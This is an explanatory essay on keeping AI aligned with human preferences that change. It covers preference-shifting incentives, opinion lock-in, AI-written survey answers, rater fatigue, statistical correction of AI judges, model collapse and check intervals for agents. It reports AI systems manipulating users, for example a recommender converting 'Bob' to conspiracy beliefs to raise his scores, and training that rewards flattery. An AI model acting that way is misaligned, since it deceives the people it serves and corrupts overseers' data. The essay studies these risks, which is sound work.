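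Chance and fatigue can't explain a trend that lasts a generation, but the figures don't show what caused it. People may have heard better arguments, met more gay couples or felt pressure to agree. Younger people may also have replaced older ones without anybody changing their mind.

### Systems that gain by changing what people want

Training an AI system on approval can reward it for changing people's views, which nobody in the kidney study was trying to do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this incentive. Standard methods score everything a system does with a single reward function. The paper's model has a different reward function for each state of mind a person could be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

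In one of their examples, a recommender system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores the conspiracy theories −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then scores them +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing them for three days gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. A system that maximises the sum of his daily scores will therefore make him a believer and keep him one. It will do this even though all his scores are sincere and it has no separate goal of persuading him.

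Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training from human feedback creates a similar incentive. Raters compare answers after reading them, so an answer can influence the judgment that decides its score. This could help explain why language models flatter people.

Making a system plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. Converting Bob isn't worthwhile until the third day, so a system that plans only one day at a time would not convert him. But the same system might choose clickbait, which gets attention today but later costs the system the user's trust.

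The scores also don't show whether an influence is good or bad. Suppose a child hates reading lessons at first but comes to love them, and the child's scores are the same as Bob's. Most people would approve of the lessons, even though the mathematics would be identical. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right standard may depend on facts outside the formal model.

### When people hear their own views repeated

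An AI system can also change people's views without gaining anything by it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from the users again. The paper suggests that this could reduce the variety of views and eventually fix a population on false or harmful ones.

Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and a number of users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own imperfect measurements and also listens to the adviser, which has learned from all the users. She treats its estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told it. She therefore counts her own evidence twice, and the adviser learns from the result. The echo grows if

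number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product of the three numbers is 1. If the product is 1.1, each round trip multiplies the influence of an early impression by 1.1, so after fifty trips that influence is about 117 times as large. New measurements arrive too slowly to outweigh it, and the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. If the product is below 1, the early impression's influence fades and the group finds the right answer.

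The condition may be harder to meet than it looks, because people may give less weight to a source that draws on a larger crowd. Models also learn from sources other than their users, and users can check facts. The theorem concerns a quantity with a true value, but no outside measurement can prove the group wrong about preferences, so the visible sign of lock-in would be a loss of variety.

Qiu and colleagues looked for that loss in two ways. They first used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, that summarised their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and models tend to give less varied answers than people do anyway.

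The second test used WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations between real users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. The researchers measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

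The paper presents this as early-stage evidence and does not establish why variety fell after updates. A new version might have been useful for a narrower set of tasks. The messages also show what people asked a chatbot about, which may differ from what they believe. The evidence that AI can change minds, such as the experiment on conspiracy beliefs, is stronger, but nobody has shown the whole loop operating in a real population.

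### Answers that people did not write

A label can also carry an AI's view because an AI wrote it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues complain in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that warnings about this often mix up different problems. A person may consult a chatbot while answering a survey, or give an AI agent the link and let it answer. An agent might also operate its own account on a survey platform without a human participant, which is much harder to do undetected. One of the five authors works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

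*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of chatbot use. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions they had made since December 2022. ChatGPT had helped with 1 per cent of the submissions, and this share didn't rise over more than three years. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once, 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

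In 55 per cent of submissions where people used ChatGPT, it contributed to subjective answers, such as attitudes and preferences, the kind of information an overseer needs to learn from people. About half of the assisted submissions included ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed formats, which Prolific's optional AI detector doesn't check. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 for which the instructions clearly banned AI.

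The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, which the study didn't cover. It could also be lower across Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

AI use can be far more common on other platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk in mid-2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected AI use if someone repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted to using AI, which was true of 8 per cent of people on Prolific and 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

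Across the main surveys, suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice questions differently from other respondents. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict data rules. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the platform could explain much of the difference. Some may also have used AI only for the written answers and clicked through the other questions at random.

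Surveys completed entirely by AI still seem rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of responses from 13 survey companies. Its detector flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them, and about 16 per cent of 400 from the other, Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that old-fashioned automated scripts probably produced them. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outside researchers can't test. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an AI could complete surveys undetected, objected to this.

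A few AI-written survey answers would barely affect an overseer's estimate of changing values, but a large share could hide the change. Suppose the share of patients who want to be told bad news plainly falls from 80 to 60 per cent, while AI-written answers still reflect the old 80 per cent. If AI wrote 1 per cent of the answers, the survey result would be 60.2 per cent. If it wrote 84 per cent, the result would be about 77 per cent, and the overseer would miss most of the change.

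None of these studies gives a separate figure for people who label data for AI companies. Their rate of AI use could differ, because they do different work and people are more likely to use AI for some tasks than for others. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used language models when asked to summarise text.

### Raters who stop checking

People who write their own answers may still judge less carefully after long use of AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less its operator practices the skills needed when the machine fails. People who supervise AI agents face long streams of actions and repeated requests for approval, and many begin to approve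 without looking closely.

If developers train on those approvals, the problem can reinforce itself. A tired supervisor approves a confident summary without checking the work behind it. Training then makes confident, easily skimmed summaries more common, which makes it even easier for the next supervisor to skip the check. This would correspond to a level in the toy chains that enlarges the error it inherits.

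Mitchell and colleagues support parts of this argument with research on automation, skill loss and people's preference for flattering models, but they don't measure the loop itself. Most of their evidence also concerns people using AI for their own work, rather than paid raters. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Their reply is plausible but still a prediction, based on the claims that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent through many steps and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

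This gives an overseer another possible cause to consider when the labels change. If raters reject 10 per cent of an agent's actions in January and 5 per cent in June, the agent may have improved, the raters may have become more tolerant, or they may have stopped checking. One of the paper's proposals is to plant known errors among the actions. If raters caught 90 per cent of the planted errors in January and only 45 per cent in June, weaker checking alone could explain the fall in rejections. Like the unchanged control idea in the Duke study, planted errors help separate a change in the judges from a change in the work.

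### Which preferences should count

Even with clean labels and careful raters, someone has to decide which of a person's preferences to follow. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a serious fault in each. Four of them give these instructions in Bob's case:

| Standard | If Bob starts as a non-believer | If Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| What he wants at each moment | Show conspiracies | Show conspiracies |
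| What he wants at the end | Show conspiracies | Show conspiracies |
| What he wanted at the start | Leave him alone | Show conspiracies |
| Only what every possible version of him accepts | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Following a person's present preferences respects her authority to change her mind. Carroll's team imagines that Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant that follows her present preferences would order the food. But a system trained to satisfy her current preferences can also succeed by changing them, for example by soothing her worries about her health until she is content with fast food.

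Later influence can't alter Alice's earlier preferences, which makes them seem safer to follow, but if she has changed her mind for good reasons, an assistant that follows them will hold her to a view she has rejected. Following a person's original wishes can also make her unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there after he has come to dislike it.

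Another standard is what a person would endorse on reflection, which would exclude choices made through fatigue or manipulation. But someone has to decide what counts as proper reflection, including how long the person thinks, what information she gets and who advises her, and these decisions could change the answer. Thinking longer doesn't always make answers more stable either. In the kidney study, people who took longer over the repeated cases changed their answers somewhat more often, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult each person found each case. They may have been considering the cases more deeply, or they may have been undecided or distracted.

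Aggregating a person's preferences over time would give weight to all of them. The simplest method adds up the person's satisfaction at each moment, but this favours converting Bob, because his many days as a contented believer would outweigh one bad day. Requiring every possible version of the person to accept an action avoids this problem, but it also gives each version a veto, so in many situations the system could do nothing.

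Carroll and colleagues also consider the preferences a person would have had if the system had never acted. This standard targets AI influence directly, but it would rule out some benefits of therapy and teaching, which are meant to change people. It also depends on a history that didn't happen. Companies could estimate that history by giving some randomly chosen users a new model later than others and comparing how the two groups' views change. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run such experiments. The results would be less informative if nearly everyone in the comparison group already used some other AI system.

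### Whether an overseer can choose the standard

An overseer with only secondhand knowledge could learn much about these standards from text, including that most people wouldn't want a decision made in exhaustion to bind them, and that many approve of education but object to manipulation. It could also learn to look for signs such as slower responses, planted errors that raters missed, or a sudden change after a model update.

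The main difficulty is choosing a standard from the same records that the standard is supposed to judge. Suppose AI influence has made most recent raters more comfortable with surveillance. A model trained on their labels will learn that people approve of surveillance, and perhaps also that they approve of how they came to that view, as a convert would approve of his own conversion. Giving more weight to older labels would avoid this problem only by assuming that the older preferences deserve more respect, which is the point in dispute.

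A human overseer has no formula for this choice either. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people often help friends whose wishes change, and do so in ways that others find acceptable, without a theory of which wishes count. But an overseer's assumptions about mistakes and motives help only where they match those of the people concerned, and if she works with AI every day, it may have influenced her too.

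When she judges on behalf of strangers, she also knows little more than a model does about why they changed. The people themselves are better placed, because they can say why they changed and whether they accept the change. Their explanations can be wrong. In the kidney study, what participants said about their priorities differed in places from the models fitted to their choices. But they have an authority over their own preferences that neither kind of overseer has. Alice's assistant could show her both requests when she isn't hungry and ask which one it should follow from then on. The wording of the question might influence her answer, so someone would have to check that too.

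## How much new human judgment is needed

An overseer can use new human judgments to correct an AI judge's current errors, update the judge as people's preferences change, keep a chain of models from drifting away from what people want, or catch mistakes during a long task. A thousand labels can be plenty for one of these uses and far too few for another. The calculations below assume that people gave the labels themselves, which isn't always true on survey platforms.

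### Correcting an AI judge

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of an assistant's answers patients would approve of. An AI judge reads 100,000 answers and approves 80 per cent. People then judge 500 of the same answers, picked at random. On those 500, the AI judge approves 81 per cent and people approve 72 per cent, so the AI judge's approval rate is about 9 points too high. The developer subtracts 9 from 80 and gets an estimate of 71 per cent.

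This method, prediction-powered inference, combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels:

estimate = average AI label on all cases + average of (human label − AI label) on the cases people judged

The second average measures the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average however poor the judge is. Pooling 500 human labels with 99,500 AI labels would still give a figure almost 9 points too high. The name dates from 2023, but *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the idea to survey sampling in the 1970s and work on missing data in the 1990s.

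A good judge also saves human labels, because its errors vary less from case to case than people's verdicts do. Let q be the correlation between human and AI labels, and n the number of human labels. If there are far more AI labels than human ones,

effective number of human labels = n / (1 − q²)

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) defines the effective number as the number of human labels that would give the same precision on their own.

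| Correlation between human and AI labels | Work done by n human labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1n |
| 0.5 | 1.3n |
| 0.7 | 2.0n |
| 0.9 | 5.3n |
| 0.95 | 10.3n |

An ordinary poll needs about 1,067 answers for a margin of error of 3 points. With an AI judge, 544 human labels are enough if the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 with human labels, and 203 are enough at 0.9. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive the rule behind these figures in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. They also explain that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no unbiased method that relies on the judge's verdicts can work with fewer human labels.

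The correlation between the judge's ratings and people's is usually lower than their rate of agreement. If people approve half of all answers and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, 85 per cent agreement gives a correlation of 0.7, and 95 per cent gives 0.9. If people approve nine answers in ten, the same 85 per cent accuracy gives a correlation of only 0.51, so n human labels with the judge are as useful as about 1.35n without it. The AI judge discussed earlier had correlations with people's scores of 0.58 for image generation and 0.17 for outreach. Using it would be equivalent to having about 50 per cent more human labels for image generation and 3 per cent more for outreach.

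These figures also depend on the developer giving AI labels the right weight. If the developer counts them in full at 70 per cent agreement on evenly split cases, the corrected estimate would need 20 per cent more human labels than a plain human average for the same precision. A tuned version of the method gives a weak judge's labels less weight, and at 70 per cent agreement it needs 16 per cent fewer human labels than the plain average.

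The developer has to estimate that weight from the human labels, which adds error when there are few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for labels that follow a bell curve, the tuned method beats a plain average of the human labels only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. With a correlation of 0.17, a developer with fewer than 37 human labels would do better to ignore the AI judge.

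The saving also shrinks if AI labels are scarce. At a correlation of 0.9, n human labels combined with AI labels are as useful as 5.3n human labels alone when AI labels are almost unlimited, 3.8n when there are ten times as many AI labels as human labels, and only 1.7n when the numbers are equal.

A correction for a judge's bias on one system may be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for a single model. If a judge overrates system A by 9 points and system B by 2, a developer who measures the bias on A and subtracts it from both will underrate B by 7 points. Each system needs its own human labels, and so may each new version of the same system.

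Correcting for judges' errors can give estimates that are reliable but imprecise. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), judges' accuracy varied substantially between comparisons. Corrected 90 per cent intervals for the share of comparisons a model won contained the true figure about as often as they should, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average.

### When the judge is no better than the system

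In recursive oversight, the judge is often weaker than the system it judges, which limits how much it can reduce the need for human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, found that if the judge is no more accurate than the system, no method of correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

A calculation with yes-or-no verdicts shows where such a limit comes from. Let a be the share of the system's answers that are good, and assume that it is more than half. Let the judge's verdicts also be right a share a of the time. A judge could achieve that by calling every answer good, which would tell the developer nothing. The most informative judge with this accuracy never approves a bad answer, and all its mistakes are rejections of good ones. Its squared correlation with the truth is 1 − 1/(2a), which gives

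effective number of human labels = at most 2a × n

If 70 per cent of the system's answers are good, n labels are at most as useful as 1.4n would otherwise be. At 90 per cent the maximum is 1.8n, and it never exceeds 2n. Dorner and colleagues report that the savings in practice are even smaller than the theoretical limit.

The condition concerns the overseer's accuracy on the question being judged, not its general ability. An overseer might be worse at chemistry than the system it supervises but better at telling whether residents would accept a proposed plant. If 90 per cent of the system's proposals are acceptable and the overseer's verdicts on them are right 95 per cent of the time, n human labels can be as useful as up to 2.7n would be without the overseer. A weak overseer can therefore escape the limit if it predicts people's judgments well enough. This gets harder as systems improve.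 If 99 per cent of a system's answers are acceptable, its overseer has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time to escape the limit.

### Training on corrected labels

Developers need labels for training as well as for measurement. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to the training method DPO. They calculate the training penalty from the AI labels, then subtract the part that comes from the judge's errors. They estimate that part on comparisons that have both a human and an AI label:

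corrected penalty = penalty with AI labels − average of (penalty with AI label − penalty with human label)

If people compared answers from an older assistant, the method gives more weight to the pairs that the new assistant is more likely to write. This fails if the new assistant writes answers that the old one almost never wrote, because people will have labelled almost no similar answers.

The paper's theoretical guarantee includes an error term proportional to √(disagreement rate / n), where n is the number of human labels. If a judge disagrees with people half as often, half as many labels are enough to keep this term the same.

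In the main tests, Xia and colleagues simulated a poor judge by flipping 40 per cent of the labels in a dataset at random, then restored the original label for a fifth of the comparisons. The table gives the trained model's percentage win rate against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | All original labels |
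|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

The correction recovered between 77 and 92 per cent of the loss caused by the bad labels. But random flips are a mild test, because they don't favour long answers or any other feature, whereas a biased judge would. They also leave very little information in the AI labels. Labels that are right 60 per cent of the time have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth, which by the earlier formula makes human labels worth only 4 per cent more. Most of the improvement may come from giving the restored labels proper weight. Xia and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on those labels alone.

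A more realistic test used a small language model as the judge and a larger one in place of people. The two agreed on 62 per cent of comparisons. The corrected model won 79.1 per cent of its comparisons, against 72.3 per cent without correction and 83.7 per cent with the larger model's labels throughout. Correction therefore recovered 60 per cent of the loss, though the larger model also judged those comparisons. The study supports using the method to bring one model's labels closer to another's, but it provides weaker evidence about real people.

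### Keeping up with changing values

A correction goes out of date when people change. The simplest way to follow them is to average the most recent labels and drop older ones. If the average covers the last m labels,

error ≈ s/√m + d × m/2

Here s is the spread of single labels, about 0.5 for yes-or-no answers that split fairly evenly, and d is how far opinion moves between one label and the next. A longer window reduces the random error in the first term but increases the lag in the second, because the average label in it is m/2 labels old.

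The error is smallest when

m = (s/d)^(2/3), which gives an error of 1.5 × (s² × d)^(1/3)

If opinion moves 5 points a year and the developer collects 1,000 labels a year, d is 0.00005. The best window is then about 460 labels, and the error is about 3.5 points.

| Labels a year | Best window | Time covered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 labels | 12 months | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 464 labels | 5.6 months | 3.5 points |
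| 8,000 | 1,857 labels | 2.8 months | 1.7 points |
| 100,000 | 10,000 labels | 1.2 months | 0.75 points |

Halving the error takes eight times as many labels. It would take four times as many if preferences were fixed, but because they drift, the developer also has to shorten the period the window covers, and some of the extra labels only replace older ones that no longer fall within it.

The formula cautiously adds the two errors as if they always had the same sign. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares instead gives a best window of about 585 labels and a typical error of 2.5 points. Halving the error still takes eight times as many labels.

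Developers need only a rough estimate of the speed of change, because doubling or halving the 460-label window raises the error by less than half a point. But large differences in speed do matter. Chatbot Arena's visitors became harsher by about 23 points a year. At that speed, the best window for 1,000 labels a year would be about 170 labels, and the error would be nearly 6 points.

A developer could instead fit a straight line to the labels and read off its latest value. This removes the lag while the trend is steady, but doubles the random error for a given number of labels. A line fitted to a year's 1,000 labels would have a random error of about 3.2 points, slightly better than the best average, but it would overshoot if the trend stopped.

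An AI judge helps here too, if the developer averages the recent differences between human and AI labels instead of the human labels. With a correlation of 0.9, the spread of those differences falls from 0.5 to 0.22, and the error with 1,000 human labels a year falls from 3.5 to 2.0 points. An old judge can still be useful if people have become stricter about everything, because the correction removes a uniform shift, but it becomes less useful if they have changed their minds about which answers are better, because the correlation then falls.

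People have to keep providing some labels even when nothing seems to have changed, because the correct labels for a set of inputs can change while the inputs stay the same, as Li and colleagues point out.

### Human data across generations

Most research on how much human data a chain of models needs is about text and images, not preference labels. Its subject is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output get worse or lose variety.

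In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on text its predecessor generated. Models whose training data kept 10 per cent of the original text predicted real text better than models whose data kept none. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original text because, as Li and colleagues note, the models trained with it were also trained for twice as many passes through the data in each generation.

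Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people have exaggerated the danger of model collapse. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of it, from any loss of quality to the disappearance of rare cases. In Shumailov's experiment, the error measure rose at first, then settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. Only some of these definitions would count that as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that many studies delete all earlier data after every generation, which developers have no reason to do. They do take the loss of rare cases seriously.

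In a toy chain of preference labels, 70 per cent of people prefer blunt answers, and the first level estimates that share from 100 human verdicts. Each later level estimates it from 100 new verdicts, sampled in line with the previous level's estimate. No level is biased, so all the error comes from chance.

| What each level learns from | Typical error at level 1 | Level 10 | Level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
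| Only the previous level's verdicts | 4.6 points | 14 points | 36 points |
| 90% previous level's verdicts, 10% new human verdicts | 4.6 points | 9.7 points | 10.3 points |
| All verdicts so far, with no new human ones | 4.6 points | 5.7 points | 5.8 points |

If each level replaces the data, every chain eventually settles on one answer, and in 70 per cent of chains the minority preference disappears. A steady supply of new human verdicts limits the error. Keeping all the verdicts limits it further, even though only 1 per cent of them come from people by level 100, because the original verdicts stay in the pool and each new batch changes the average less. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern in studies of generated data, where error can stay bounded if models train on all the data so far, but models trained on fixed-size samples of that data can still get worse.

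Bias changes the size of the errors but not the ranking of the chains over a hundred levels. If each level's verdicts lean 2 points further towards bluntness, the chain that replaces its data moves steadily towards unanimity. With 10 per cent new human verdicts, the error from bias levels off at 18 points. In the chain that keeps all its data, this error is about 8 points at level 100 and never stops growing, though it grows ever more slowly.

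Keeping every verdict is the best policy for preventing collapse, but it can be the worst for tracking preferences that change. If people come to prefer gentle answers, a chain that keeps all its verdicts but gets no new human ones will never reflect the change. The chain with 10 per cent new human verdicts will reflect it, with a lag of about ten levels.

#### When people choose the outputs

People often choose which outputs the next model learns from, as when users of an image generator save one picture out of four. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop, modelling the choices with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. If users choose from many options, each round of training multiplies an output's probability by an amount proportional to exp(score). The paper shows that t rounds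 have the same effect as ordinary training from human feedback with the penalty for changing the model weighted by 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round.

Suppose half of a model's answers are blunt and half are gentle, and users choose the blunt one 70 per cent of the time when they see one of each. If users pick from many answers at a time, the blunt share rises to 70 per cent after one round, 84 per cent after two and 99 per cent after five. People make every choice in this loop, but gentle answers almost vanish even though users prefer them 30 per cent of the time. Ferbach and colleagues prove that without other data, the model converges on the highest-scoring outputs and their scores stop varying.

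Mixing in data from outside the loop prevents this. If half of the training data in each round comes from the original even mix, the blunt share settles at about 66 per cent. Here the outside data preserve variety and the choices improve the average score, so a developer who wants both effects needs to combine outside data with the choices.

#### A threshold for human data

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, look for a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. In their model, each step adds synthetic and human data to the training set, and the human data always comes from the same distribution. They measure the distance between distributions with the Fisher-Rao metric, which still registers differences when there are many possible outcomes. By this measure, guaranteeing stability requires more human data than earlier work had suggested.

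For a choice between two answers, with no training error and models that reproduce the proportions they learned, their condition comes to roughly

human items per synthetic item ≥ 2 / (minority share)²

For a 70 to 30 split, this requires about 22 human items for each synthetic one, and for a preference held by 1 per cent of people, it requires 20,000. Meeting this threshold is sufficient for the proof to work, but it isn't the minimum developers need. Under the same assumptions, the paper's equation leads back to the human distribution with any positive share of human data, only more slowly if the share is small.

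The outcome depends heavily on whether models reproduce the split in human preferences they learned. If 70 per cent of people prefer blunt answers, an AI judge that always gives the likelier verdict labels every comparison "blunt". If the developer pools its labels with an equal number of human ones, 85 per cent of the labels favour bluntness. The figure rises to 97 per cent with ten AI labels for each human label, and is still 73 per cent with nine human labels for each AI label. Recording the judge's probabilities, as the Constitutional AI study did, would avoid much of this distortion if the probabilities matched the human split. Prediction-powered inference would correct the average whether or not they matched.

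#### From generated text to preference labels

The general findings about model collapse probably hold for preference labels too, since the same math applies whenever each model in a chain learns proportions from samples of the previous model's output. Replacing human data with model-generated labels is riskier than adding those labels to it, and minority preferences are at risk of being lost, just as rare sentences are.

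These percentages don't carry over to preference labels, because a page of human text contains far more information than a choice between two answers. Studies of collapse also usually treat the human distribution as fixed and test whether a model can still produce human-like output, but an overseer could write varied text while misjudging which answers people want. On the other hand, the human text that most overseers also learn from may protect them even if all their labels come from models, but none of these studies measures that protection.

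### How far apart checks can be

On a long task, developers have to decide how many steps an AI system can take before someone checks its work. Li and colleagues ask for the longest stretch that still has an acceptable chance of containing no errors. If p is again the minimum reliability of each step and τ is the target for the whole stretch, then

longest stretch = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

| Reliability of each step | Steps with a 50% target | Steps with a 90% target |
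|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 |

Allowing the 13 steps mentioned earlier therefore means accepting an almost even chance that something goes wrong before each check. At the same reliability, a developer who wants a 90 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong can allow only two steps.

The formula assumes that each stretch starts from a correct state and that p holds in every situation the system might meet. It doesn't require errors to be independent. A step that does irreversible damage must count as wrong, even if a later step cleans up after it. The formula also treats each step as either right or wrong, but small shifts in an overseer's standard, each acceptable in itself, could pass every check and still add up to a large change.

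Li and colleagues also calculate the risk that remains when checks are imperfect. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each 95 per cent reliable, and is checked every 13 steps, which takes eight checks. If each check corrects 99 per cent of the faulty work it receives, the chance that at least one leaves an error behind is at most 3.83 per cent. With a single check at the end, the chance is at most 0.994 per cent.

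These figures don't show that checking once is better, because both are upper limits and they measure different things. The first counts any failed check along the way, even if a later one repairs the damage. The comparison also uses the same 99 per cent success rate for both kinds of check, but someone who reviews 100 steps that build on each other will probably find fewer of the errors than someone who reviews 13. If the final check corrected only 80 per cent of faulty work, the limit for a single check would be about 20 per cent. A check at the end is also too late for irreversible actions, though *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents usually worked from start to finish and users inspected only the result.

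A more reliable system needs fewer checks while it works, but developers need more human judgments to establish that it is reliable. To be 95 per cent confident that its steps are right at least 95 per cent of the time, they have to test 59 steps and find no errors. Establishing 99 per cent reliability with the same confidence takes 299 error-free tests, and 99.9 per cent takes 2,995. The tested steps must resemble those the system will take later, and developers have to repeat the tests if the system or people's standards change.

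### Which cases people should judge

Human labels are most useful where the judge's errors vary most. For example, a judge might get 2 per cent of routine cases wrong and 30 per cent of hard cases wrong. If 90 per cent of cases are routine and 10 per cent are hard, most labels in a random sample go to routine cases, where there is little to correct. When errors are equally likely in either direction, the best plan is to use 30 per cent of the labels on the hard cases. A thousand labels divided this way measure the judge's bias as precisely as about 1,450 assigned at random.

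The developer must then undo the uneven selection, or hard cases would count for too much:

estimate = average AI label + average over all cases of (human label − AI label) / chance of selection

The second average uses zero for cases that people didn't judge. When labels differ in cost, the best probability of selecting a case for labeling is proportional to the spread of the judge's errors divided by the square root of the label's cost. If an expert's label costs four times as much, the developer should ask for it half as often. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a version of the method for deciding case by case whether a human label is worth its price.

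Every kind of case needs some chance of human review, including those where the judge is confident. If people saw only the uncertain cases, they would miss the judge's errors on routine ones, which would distort the overall figure by 1.8 points if they were all in the same direction. A judge's confidence is also a poor guide to errors that models share. In the test of nine models described earlier, some unanimous verdicts were wrong, and sending only disagreements to people would have missed all of them.

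Developers need to choose cases differently when the labels are for training. Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, describes active learning, in which developers ask people about the cases likely to improve the model most, such as unusual cases or ones the model is uncertain about. An overseer that has to learn new values would also need the contrasting pairs of answers described earlier.

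The amount of human checking needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how likely it is. Li and colleagues suggest that once people have approved the specification, work that a program can fully verify, such as proof checking, needs almost no further human checking. They call for regular sampled audits of recommendations and content screening, and for checks before irreversible actions on long tasks. They also cite experiments in which a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human audits made a stronger, untrusted model safer to use.

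#### Why there is no single percentage

Some human input is necessary at the start. Makrehchi considers a computer that tries every possible set of yes-or-no labels for a collection of examples and keeps the set that works best on a few cases people have labelled. For 100 examples there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, and each extra example doubles the number, so faster machines barely help. A language model avoids this search because it has already learned from human text which labels are plausible. The argument therefore shows that human information is needed, but not how much of it must be labels.

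After that, precision depends much more on the number of human labels than on their share of the total. Without an AI judge, an overseer that tracks people's views on 50 separate questions, each moving 5 points a year, needs 50,000 human labels a year to meet a target error of 3.5 points. With a judge, it needs about 25,500 at a correlation of 0.7 and 9,500 at 0.9. If views move only 1 point a year, the last figure falls to 1,900.

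With 9,500 human labels, the error is almost the same whether the judge produces a million labels a year or 100 million, although the human labels fall from about 1 per cent of the total to about 0.01 per cent. A developer who wants the same accuracy for each of ten groups of users needs ten times as many human labels, and someone has to decide which groups to count separately.
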